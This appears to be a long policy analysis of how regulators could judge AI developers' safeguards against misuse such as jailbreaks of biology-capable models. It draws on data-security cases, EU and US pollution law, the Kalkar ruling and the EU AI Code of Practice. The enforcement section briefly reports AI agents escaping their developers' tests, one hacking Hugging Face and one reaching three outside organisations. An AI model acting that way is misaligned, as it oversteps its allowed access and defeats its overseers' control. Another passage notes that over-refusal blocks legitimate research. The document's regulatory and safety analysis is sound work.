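Suppose a law required AI developers to maintain misuse safeguards appropriate to the risk, and an outsider jailbroke a biology-capable model. Under the Court of Justice's approach, the jailbreak alone would not prove a breach. The developer would have to show that its safeguards were appropriate, and a court would examine both its written safety policy and how the safeguards worked in practice.

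Much would depend on whether the developer knew, or should have known, about the weakness. A developer that left a publicly known weakness open for months, such as the weakness behind the AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak, would be in a similar position to South Staffordshire with its unpatched servers. A jailbreak that an expert had to invent would be much weaker evidence of carelessness. If someone in March used a technique that the developer's own testers had reported in January, the developer would have even less excuse than Wyndham had after its second attack.

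A rule that penalises developers only for weaknesses they know about would reward them for not looking for others, like the firm that avoids planning in Coglianese and Lazer's model. The ICO dealt with this problem by treating the absence of vulnerability scans as a failing in its own right. An AI regulator could likewise treat a failure to test safeguards, or to follow public reports of new jailbreaks, as a breach.

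A jailbreak is probably more like the phishing email than the ZeroLogon flaw, because developers should expect that someone will eventually find one, just as large companies should expect that someone will eventually open a bad attachment. The regulator can then ask what the developer had in place to notice and limit the misuse. If the developer monitored its own chatbot but not businesses' use of the same model through their own software, a regulator could prove that gap as easily as the ICO proved the 5% figure. However, developers have less time to contain a jailbreak. South Staffordshire's attacker spent weeks moving through the network, whereas a jailbroken model can give a dangerous answer in seconds. Monitoring therefore helps most against attackers who need many answers over a long period, as a novice trying to build a biological weapon probably would.

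The burden of proof may matter even more for AI than for data. In the Eleventh Circuit's example, two equally good experts disagreed and the FTC lost because it had to prove its case. In VB's case, the same tie would go against the tax agency because the agency bore the burden. Experts on AI safeguards will often disagree because the field is young, so whoever bears the burden will lose many cases that a more settled science could decide. Putting the burden on developers makes sense because they have the logs and test results. But a developer unsure it can prove its safeguards adequate may refuse more legitimate questions about biology.

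### Differences between stolen data and misused models

The ICO could compare South Staffordshire's security with years of official advice on passwords, updates and monitoring. AI regulators have far less to draw on. The AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards, and FAR.AI has proposed its minimum test, but neither is an agreed list of the controls a developer needs at each level of risk. A regulator could prove that a developer had no monitoring or had ignored a public jailbreak for months, but would find it much harder to prove that a classifier should have been twice as good. New York's approach would be hard to copy for the same reason, except for basic measures that most experts accept.

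Software fixes also tend to be more complete than fixes for jailbreaks. Installing the update for ZeroLogon protects a server against that flaw, and the company's customers hardly notice. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests, and an attacker might still find a variation of the jailbreak that it misses. A legal duty to "fix" every known jailbreak would therefore be unrealistic. A regulator could instead require a developer to investigate a report within a set time, reduce the risk, and test whether the change worked. If the remaining risk was too high, the developer might have to restrict access.

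The burden of strict safeguards also falls on different people in AI than in data security. A hospital that encrypts its records pays for the encryption, and its patients benefit. Stricter AI filters burden researchers to protect people who may never have used the model. A court applying the cost-benefit test in Wyndham could consider these burdens, but it would have to weigh many small losses to research against a slight chance of a very large number of deaths.

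In a data breach, most of the harm falls on people whose information the company held. South Staffordshire could identify these people and notified 390,628 of them. Some complained to the ICO, and the GDPR allows people in their position to claim compensation. The future victims of a biological attack have no account with the AI developer and no way of knowing that a stranger has obtained dangerous instructions. There would also be no stolen personal data on the dark web to reveal the failure. An AI regulator that waited for complaints, as data protection authorities often can, might hear of a serious failure only after an attack.

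## Requirements to use the state of the art

New York's financial regulator had to amend its cybersecurity rules after criminals learned to take over phone numbers. A legislature can avoid some of this work by requiring companies to use the best methods available at the time. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without a new vote. Article 32 of the GDPR does this only loosely, because it makes the state of the art one factor to weigh against cost and risk. Environmental law goes further, with a procedure for determining what the best methods can achieve and requiring other firms to match it.

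### How the EU sets limits for factories

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive covers some 75,000 installations, according to EU-BRITE, the EU office that coordinates the technical work. The installations' pollution limits must reflect the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means that firms in the industry could adopt the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. A technique includes a plant's equipment and how people run and maintain it.

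Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), a working group of national officials, companies and environmental groups begins by gathering data from individual plants. For each plient, it needs both the emissions and the techniques that produced them. Averages across several plants are usually not enough, because nobody could tell which technique produced which result.

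The Seville office then drafts a reference document, which describes the techniques, identifies the best available ones and gives the ranges of emissions that plants achieve with them in normal operation. The low end of each range comes from the best plant's performance, and the high end reflects the spread of results among plants that use the chosen techniques. In the Commission's hypothetical example, the range for organic vapours is 10 to 20 milligrams of carbon per cubic metre of gas at new plants, and 20 to 30 at existing ones. The working group may leave out the best plant if it gives a reason, for instance that the plant does worse on another measure.

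Once the Commission has adopted the conclusions, with a committee of member states involved, national authorities must use them to set permits. The amended directive (European Union, 2024) requires an authority to set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques, but the authority may not prescribe a particular technique. The operator must analyse whether it can reach the strictest end of the range. An authority may allow emissions above the range only if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit, and it must reassess the exemption at least every four years. Operators submit monitoring results at least once a year, so the authority can usually establish a breach by comparing the results with the limit.

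This process is slow. Drafting a reference document takes 24 to 39 months, and the Commission aims to replace each one within eight years. Authorities then have four years to update permits and ensure that plants comply. A technique that matures just after a document appears could therefore go unrecognized for eight years and take another four to affect every plant.

Officials can also weaken the standard when they apply it. The European Union noted, when explaining its 2024 amendments, that authorities had been setting the laxest limits in the allowed range, which discouraged leading firms from adopting better techniques. An evaluation had also found the directive "not dynamic enough". The amendments required authorities to set the strictest achievable limit and created a centre to track emerging techniques.

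### The best 12% in American air law

The US Clean Air Act bases its minimum standards for toxic air pollutants on the best-performing plants. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, as the D.C. Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, explained. According to a ruling published by FindLaw, the 12% rule applies to categories of 30 or more plants. For smaller categories, the Act uses the best five. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider cost when it sets this minimum, called the floor, but may do so when deciding whether to demand more.

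Congress chose this method because the EPA's earlier health-based standards had run into uncertainty over which pollutants were dangerous. A regulator can measure what a good plant emits without working out how many deaths the emissions will cause. The same shortcut is attractive for misuse safeguards because estimates of the remaining harm are very uncertain.

A floor based on existing performance makes weaker firms catch up but requires little of the leaders. A technology-forcing rule sets a level that no firm has reached and a deadline for reaching it. Congress did this in 1970, when it required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from car exhausts by the mid-1970s. Carmakers did not yet have the technology, and the government postponed the deadlines several times, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from 1975. A legislature could set a similar deadline for resistance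 to jailbreaks, though it would have less reason to expect success because attackers adapt.

### The Kalkar reactor

In 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous. The German Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and distinguished three ways a law can refer to technology. The safeguard examples in the table are hypothetical.

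| Standard | What it refers to | Drawback | A misuse safeguard that might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | It lags behind new technology | Refusal training with an ordinary input filter |
| State of the art | Advanced methods, even without general acceptance or long use | Agencies and courts find the facts harder to establish | A better filter that one developer has shown to work |
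| State of science and technology | What current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | The authority must keep up with research | Whatever would stop the attack, even if nobody has built it |

The strictest of these standards requires the authority to refuse a licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet provide it. A duty to use the state of the art is less strict, because it requires only the best that engineers can already do.

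The judges accepted some legal uncertainty because they thought fixed safety rules would hold back technical progress and so make people less safe. An authority could license a reactor even if it could not rule out future damage with certainty, but the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be. The scheme has since spread well beyond reactors. An article from DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association, traces it to Kalkar and mentions about 40 formulas of this kind in German legislation.

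### The Code's definitions

The EU Code uses some of the same words with different meanings. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at assessing and reducing that risk at any given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If a single laboratory develops a stronger filter than the one all the leading developers consider the best, the new filter may be the state of the art while the other remains best practice.

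Best practice resembles the accepted rules in Kalkar, except that the regulated companies decide what is accepted. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. If none of them monitored business customers, the lack of monitoring could become accepted practice. The state of the art is a better standard in this respect because outside research counts towards it.

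According to the recitals, which guide the interpretation of the Code, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A developer could perhaps rule it out for a model with very little knowledge of biology, but would struggle to do so for a capable model with an ordinary filter. The Code's definition of the state of the art omits cost, which is part of the European definition of an available technique. Cost can still matter under a separate recital that calls for measures proportionate to the risk.

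A developer that relies on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one must keep a justification for its choice and give it to the AI Office on request. But the Code has no equivalent of the Seville reference document, so nobody can look up how well a state-of-the-art safeguard performs. The chairs recommended that the chapter be reviewed about every two years and that the AI Office provide continuous guidance in between. Without such guidance, each developer will describe the state of the art for itself, and the AI Office will have to decide whether the description is right.

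### A reference cycle for misuse safeguards

A regulator could fill this gap with a faster version of the Seville process. Suppose eight developers each sell a model that could give real help with a biological weapon. Each developer reports which safeguards protect each deployment, how often they block legitimate requests, and how quickly staff close suspicious accounts. Independent testers then run 100 comparable attack campaigns against each model. The numbers of successful campaigns against the eight models are 2, 4, 6, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 60.

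The regulator now has to turn eight results into one reference level. Twelve per cent of eight is about one developer, so the American formula would set the level at 2%, the best developer's result. But that developer's two successes in 100 campaigns are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so it may only have been lucky. The average of the best five is 9.4%, which is lenient because it includes two developers far behind the top three. A European-style range would work better. If the top three use similar safeguards, the regulator could publish a range of 2% to 6%, treat 6% as the limit, and make each developer explain why it can't get closer to 2%.

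A developer that scores well only because it refuses too many requests shouldn't set the required level. The Seville rules deal with a similar problem, where a plant reduces one kind of pollution by increasing another. The regulator could likewise exclude any developer that blocks more than a set share of legitimate requests, and explain the exclusion.

New models would have to meet the limit when they are released, as new plants must under American law. Models already on sale might get three months to comply. That is a short time to rebuild a filter, but a developer that missed the deadline could restrict biology questions to vetted users until the filter was ready.

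The reference level would also need an expiry date, perhaps six months after publication, with new tests and new attacks before each renewal. Safeguards and attacks change too quickly for the Seville timetable, under which even the fastest review takes two years. The regulator would have to publish test results in short notices instead of negotiating a long document. This would give developers less time to point out mistakes.

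A new attack could also raise the best developer's figure, say from 2% to 40%, before the reference level expired. Recalculating the level from the leaders' results would make the limit much looser just as the danger increased, but keeping the old limit would immediately put every developer in breach. The regulator should probably keep the old limit, give developers a few weeks to comply again, and require them to restrict access in the meantime.

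### Few firms and secret defences

If there are only eight developers, the best of them would set the standard even if the whole industry were weak. Regulators of factories have far more plants to compare. They may also rely on evidence from a single plant anywhere in the world, as long as the working group checks that others could use the technique. An AI regulator could also consider a defence demonstrated by a university, but it would need to know whether the defence still works with millions of users and how it affects legitimate requests.

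Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The European Commission could treat confidentiality as "generally not an issue" for factories because the work relies on emissions data that are already public. Publishing how an AI filter works might help attackers get past it, a risk that chimney filters don't carry. The Code therefore lets developers remove details from their published summaries if publishing them would undermine a safeguard. The amended emissions directive offers a partial solution. Companies' confidential data go to the Commission and to officials who have signed non-disclosure agreements, while most other participants see an anonymous version. But with only eight developers, each could probably guess which data came from which rival. A regulator could still publish the reference level and the general types of safeguard behind it, but a weak developer would learn less from this than a factory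 owner learns from a reference document.

The leading developer may not want its results to count towards the limit, because the limit would also apply to its own next model and it might want to relax its filter later if customers complained about refusals. This could matter more to it than forcing rivals to spend money on meeting a strict limit. It could keep its best defence out of its products, and independent tests of those products would not reveal this. The regulator could reduce this incentive by exempting any developer whose result tightens the limit from further tightening for a year.

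Smaller developers would find the limit harder to afford. The American floor is set without regard to cost, and the European exemption depends on a plant's location or technical characteristics, so a firm doesn't qualify just for being small. The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, such as exemptions from some reporting. That is a reasonable concession, but a small company shouldn't be allowed weaker safeguards if its model is as capable as the others, because attackers could switch to it. The regulator could pay for the small company's tests, or require leading developers to license their filters at a fair price.

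### Copying the technique or matching the result

A developer that licensed the leader's filter would be using the same technique but might not get the same result. The leader may have trained the filter on its own model's answers, and another model may phrase dangerous help differently. The leader may also have staff who investigate every alert, while the licensee leaves alerts unreviewed.

American courts have dealt with this problem in air pollution law. *Sierra Club v. EPA* recounts an earlier case in which the EPA identified the technology used by the median plant among the best-performing 12% of hazardous waste burners. The EPA then set the limit at the worst performance of any plant with that technology. The court rejected this because plants with the same equipment can emit very different amounts, and the Clean Air Act requires a floor based on what the best plants achieve. The technology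 alone does not prove compliance, but the D.C. Circuit (2024) observed that, in practice, a plant often needs technology at least as good as its peers' to meet such a limit.

European law lets an operator use techniques other than those in a reference document if they protect the environment at least as well. The Code's recitals similarly credit a developer that achieves equal or better safety by other, more efficient means. For example, a company that sells only to a few hundred vetted laboratories might match the leader's result with a much simpler filter, since few attackers would get an account.

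Rules that require developers to match the leading developer's results leave more room for invention than rules that require the same methods, but the regulator needs skilled testers to enforce them. If it can't afford them, it may end up checking only whether developers have installed the leader's filter, and they will have little reason to do more.

### When the best safeguard is not good enough

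Comparing developers shows which ones are behind, but not whether the leader is safe. Suppose every developer meets the 6% limit and 20 people a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack. On average, 1.2 of them get past the safeguards. If the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds 0.012 attacks a year. If a later model raises the chance by 50 points, the same safeguard allows 0.6 extra attacks a year, or more than one every two years, and the developer still complies with a duty to use the state of the art.

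Lawmakers faced this problem in pollution control and added a separate test. Within eight years of setting a technology-based standard, the EPA must assess the remaining health risks and decide whether the standard protects the public with "an ample margin of safety". It must also review new technology every eight years. In Europe, if local air or water would otherwise fail to meet its quality standard, an authority must impose stricter conditions than the best available techniques can achieve, for example by limiting how much a plant operates.

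A regulator could restrict an AI model much as it limits a plant's operation. If the best available safeguards leave too much risk, it could require the developer to offer the model only to vetted users, remove the model's most dangerous knowledge, or delay its release. The Kalkar judges' principle that graver harms must be less probable would justify such a step for a model that could help cause a pandemic, even if its developer had the best safeguards of any company. But the regulator would first have to decide how much risk is too much, which it can't do by ranking developers.

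## How the EU Code of Practice judges misuse safeguards

In the EU, the developer first decides how much risk is too much, and the AI Office can challenge that decision. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets the underlying duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

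The word "mitigate" doesn't specify how much a developer must reduce a risk. A developer that reduced the chance of a biological attack by a tenth would have mitigated the risk, and so would one that nearly eliminated it. The voluntary Code fills in some of the detail. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed it. GovAI notes that the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of developers who comply in some other way.

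### From a risk scenario to a release decision

Before a company releases a chatbot that could help a student grow a dangerous virus, it needs a framework, a document that explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

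The Code of Practice published by the European Commission requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a biology student with access to a university laboratory questions the chatbot for several months. In another, a well-funded group hires someone who is good at jailbreaks. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

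It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, the company must also divide each of the four named risks into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company might put a model in Tier 1 if it answers textbook questions, in Tier 2 if it doubles the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks, and in Tier 3 if it lets novices do as well as trained biologists. Suppose the tests put the chatbot in Tier 2.

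The framework must describe the safeguards that a Tier 2 model needs, but only at a high level. Because only the tiers must be measurable, a company could define precisely how dangerous a model must be before it needs "strong, layered protection" without defining how long that protection must hold against an attacker.

Next, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, including the possibility that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the company chooses its size. Suppose the company will accept the risk if no more than 10% of serious attackers get past the safeguards, and its tests suggest that 6% would. It can release the chatbot if it allows for new jailbreaks raising that figure by half, to 9%, but not if it allows for them doubling it, to 12%.

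Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take steps such as delaying the release, restricting access or improving the safeguards, and then assess the risk again. These requirements cover further development and use as well as sale, so a company can't avoid them by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

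### Testing safeguards under attack

Measure 5.1 sets the main standard for misuse safeguards. They must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. The company must take into account how it distributes the model, so a chatbot open to the public may need stronger filters than one that 200 vetted laboratories use. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, including filtering the training data, blocking dangerous answers and limiting access to vetted users, but none is compulsory.

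Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test its safeguards under attack, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. A Tier 2 chatbot needs extensive testing because it is acceptable only with its safeguards, while a model that knows little biology needs much less. The company must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. A company that only reran last year's jailbreaks would probably breach this requirement.

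Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the company's scenarios. This rule is mainly meant to stop developers from underestimating a model because their testers asked it poor questions. It should also apply to safeguard tests, because they are part of the same evaluations.

The scenarios a company writes therefore affect how hard its test is. If the company describes only the student, testers with a student's skills may be enough. If it also describes the well-funded group, it has to find testers with professional jailbreaking skills. The AI Security Institute expects novices to take far longer than its own experts to find a jailbreak, so a safeguard could pass against the student and fail against the group. The AI Office could object that an undemanding scenario is unrealistic, but it would need evidence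 about who is likely to attack.

The Code is more specific about testers' qualifications and time. It gives a doctorate or three years of relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Even if one tester spent all 160 working hours attacking the chatbot and never found a universal jailbreak, this would show with 95% confidence only that finding one takes more than about 53 hours on average. The 20 days also have to cover designing the test and analysing the results.

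### The Model Report and what forces an update

The company presents all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and a list of foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the model at its full ability. The company must also describe every safeguard, explain how it meets Measure 5.1, and state its limitations.

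This resembles the safety cases that operators of British oil platforms have to produce, but the company doesn't need the regulator's approval before it starts selling. It normally has to submit the report by the release date. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so the chatbot could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed test results.

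The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help in checking whether the questions were sensible, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If 1% of attacks succeeded, five samples would include a successful one only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for safeguard tests.

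Measure 7.2's requirement to list the conditions under which a company's justification would fail could become one of the easiest duties to enforce. Suppose a company writes that its justification fails if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than a week. If that happens and the company doesn't update its report, the AI Office can prove a breach without deciding how robust the safeguards ought to be. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to write a vaguer condition, such as "a substantial decline in safeguard performance". The AI Office could discourage this by refusing to accept vague conditions.

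Measure 7.6 also requires an update after other events that materially undermine the justification, such as serious incidents, near misses, and changes in what the model can do or how people use it. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident.

If a stranger got pathogen instructions from this chatbot, as in the earlier March example, the company should treat the event as at least a possible near miss and check whether its safeguards are still good enough. If they aren't, it must improve them or restrict access, and update the report within a "reasonable" time. The Code doesn't set a number of days for the update, but the company must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

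The deadline is stricter for deliberate changes. If customers complain about refusals and the company wants to loosen its filter enough to undermine the original justification, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, except when the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", such as its access to tools, have not changed. A better jailbreak can make an unchanged model more dangerous, yet a developer could argue that the exception still applies. The AI Office would then have to rely on the general duty to update when the justification fails, which depends on the developer noticing the problem.

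### Who decides what is sufficient

The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough to keep the risk acceptable, which is an outcome standard. But it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of expert hours or a limit on expected harm. To determine what "sufficiently robust" means for the chatbot, the AI Office has to consult the company's own criteria for acceptable risk.

Two companies might have identical safeguards that an expert can defeat in about 100 hours. If Company A's framework requires safeguards to last 40 hours and Company B's requires 400, Company A can release its model, but Company B can't without breaking its own framework, even though their products are equally safe. A regulator who only checks whether companies follow their own criteria therefore gives them a reason to write lenient ones.

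Company A must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can reject a poor justification. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, a standard that does not depend on the company's opinion. On this reading, 40 hours could be too few even if Company A sincerely believed they were enough.

To win that argument, though, the AI Office would need its own view of how long is long enough. Equally qualified experts might disagree about that, as in the LabMD case. The Commission could then lose, because in a case about a fine it would presumably have to prove the breach. It would have a much stronger case if Company A had never tested its safeguards against jailbreaks, had left a known weakness out of its report, or had released a model that failed its own criteria.

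### A defined thief and an undefined misuser

The Code is much more specific about preventing model theft. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters, so Commitment 6 sets separate security duties. The developer must protect the model against at least the attackers described in the glossary, and against insiders.

| | Protection against theft | Protection against misuse |
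|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure, but no inside access | Whoever the developer describes in its scenarios |
| Measures | A list that includes multi-factor authentication, encrypted storage and access checks at least every six months | Eight kinds of example |
| Freedom to do something else | Yes, if the alternative achieves the same listed objective | Yes, if the safeguards are appropriate and sufficiently robust |
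| A breach that is easy to prove | A listed control is missing and nothing equivalent replaces it | The developer did no testing under attack |

A similar description of misusers would remove some of the developer's discretion. For biology, it might specify two people with biology degrees, ordinary computer skills, three months, €20,000 and normal customer accounts. They should also be allowed to use any published jailbreak. The safeguards would have to stop them from getting accurate answers to more than half of a confidential set of questions.

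Every developer would then have to test against at least this pair, whatever attackers its own scenarios included. The results would be easier to compare, and a developer could no longer pass by assuming an incompetent attacker. But the AI Office would still need to decide how many failures to allow. If 20 pairs each tried for three months and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. That test would cost €400,000 in attackers' budgets alone and take half of the six-month reporting period.

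The definition is far more useful for proving that safeguards are too weak. If a tester with less time and skill than the defined pair gets the answers, the pair could have got them too, so the AI Office needs only one such demonstration. Safeguards like those the AI Security Institute defeated in 10 minutes would fail under almost any sensible description of an attacker. As with FAR.AI's minimum test, passing would not prove that the safeguards were sufficient.

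The security duties combine a description of the thief with specific measures that are easy to check. The AI Office can check whether a developer uses multi-factor authentication, so it is unlikely to spend €1 million on a simulated theft. A description of misusers would likewise work better with a short list of basic measures, such as monitoring accounts for repeated attacks, testing against published jailbreaks, and investigating reports within a fixed time.

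The AI Office might be able to describe the minimum attacker for each named risk without waiting for a new version of the Code. Under a recital, signatories will interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, so that guidance could include the description. A developer might object that this adds a duty instead of explaining an existing one. The AI Office could reply that nobody can tell whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust" without knowing which attackers it has to resist.

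### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

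The Commission adopted the detailed procedure in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. In urgent cases, where it provisionally finds a breach and there is a risk of serious harm, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market even before formally opening a case. It could use this power against a chatbot with a public jailbreak that the developer refused to deal with.

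The AI Office prefers to begin with private talks, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". This is sensible when neither side knows exactly what good safeguards look like, and a developer may be more open about a weakness if it doesn't expect a fine. But other companies can't learn from talks that are private. American companies could learn what reasonable security meant from the FTC's published complaints, but there is no similar public record for Measure 5.1 yet.

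The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that these questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor use after release. Only some of the leading developers received them, because the Commission was already in close contact with others.

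A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A developer that exaggerated its safeguards in reply to a formal request could therefore be fined even if the AI Office couldn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

Later inquiries have focused on AI agents that escaped from the companies' own tests. An OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but that the AI Office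 found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

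The Commission does not appear to have published any decision on whether a developer's misuse safeguards are adequate. The current inquiries may not produce one, because they mainly concern models that escaped rather than customers who jailbroke them. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. A case about a jailbroken chatbot would avoid that dispute, since the chatbot would already be on the market, but the AI Office would have to explain what "sufficiently robust" means.

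The AI Office would also need enough experts. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because these specialists can work for AI companies or for Britain's AI Security Institute.

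Forty people can read the reports but couldn't repeat many of the tests. If ten developers each reported twice a year on two leading models, they would produce 40 reports, each covering the four named risks. Having three people spend 20 business days checking each risk in each report would take 9,600 person-days a year, or about 44 full-time staff. The AI Office will have to choose a few claims to check closely, and those about safeguards against biological misuse are good candidates.

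### Comparing developers and leaving them room

Even a scoring rule can make developers' results hard to compare, the problem GovAI raised in its October 2026 report on biological risk. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example. When OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15. It scores 85% by OpenAI's method, but a developer that counts refusals as failures would report 60%. If Tier 2 begins at 80%, the same model would need stronger safeguards at OpenAI than at the other developer.

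OpenAI's choice is more cautious because it is less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The AI Office can account for this only if it knows which scoring method each developer used. The Code requires developers to explain their scoring, but staff still have to find the explanation in each report and work out how the method affects the result.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, some of which would need new guidance or a revised Code. Two address the gaps in the chatbot's assessment. Developers would link each capability threshold to a named response, so a phrase such as "strong, layered protection" would no longer be enough for Tier 2. They would also report how well their safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse. GovAI also wants developers to assess versions for trusted users, which may have weaker safeguards and which evaluators have examined less consistently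 than public versions. A universal jailbreak is less serious in these versions if the developer has checked every user carefully, but a stolen account could be a much bigger problem.

There are good reasons to leave developers some freedom. The Code's recitals call finding the most effective safeguards an evolving challenge, and encourage methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting a model's usefulness in medicine. Martino Lena also doubts that regulators can set lasting safety standards while the technology changes so quickly. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make value judgements. Developers would still make their own choices at each point, but they would have to explain them, which would show outsiders that a choice had been made.

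These arguments are strongest for the choice of safeguards and tests, where the developer usually knows more than the regulator. They are weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because technical knowledge doesn't entitle a developer to make that decision for other people. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers object that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

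If developers tested their safeguards against the same kind of attacker and reported the results in the same format, they could still design their own safeguards, and the AI Office could more easily recognise lenient criteria. For example, if most developers required their safeguards to withstand that attacker for at least 200 hours and Company A required only 40, the AI Office could ask Company A to justify the difference.

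## US state disclosure laws and federal review of new models

California's attorney general could not ask Company A for that justification. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but the developers decide how much risk is acceptable. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The federal government has opposed such state rules, and in June 2026 it acted against a particular model without any published standard.

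### What SB 53 requires

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt from those duties, however capable its model.

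The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon, unless the information is already public in much the same form. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Developers therefore have to plan for a novice who jailbreaks a chatbot to make a pathogen, but apparently not for a criminal who jailbreaks one and directs the hacking personally.

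A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Four matter most for misuse safeguards:

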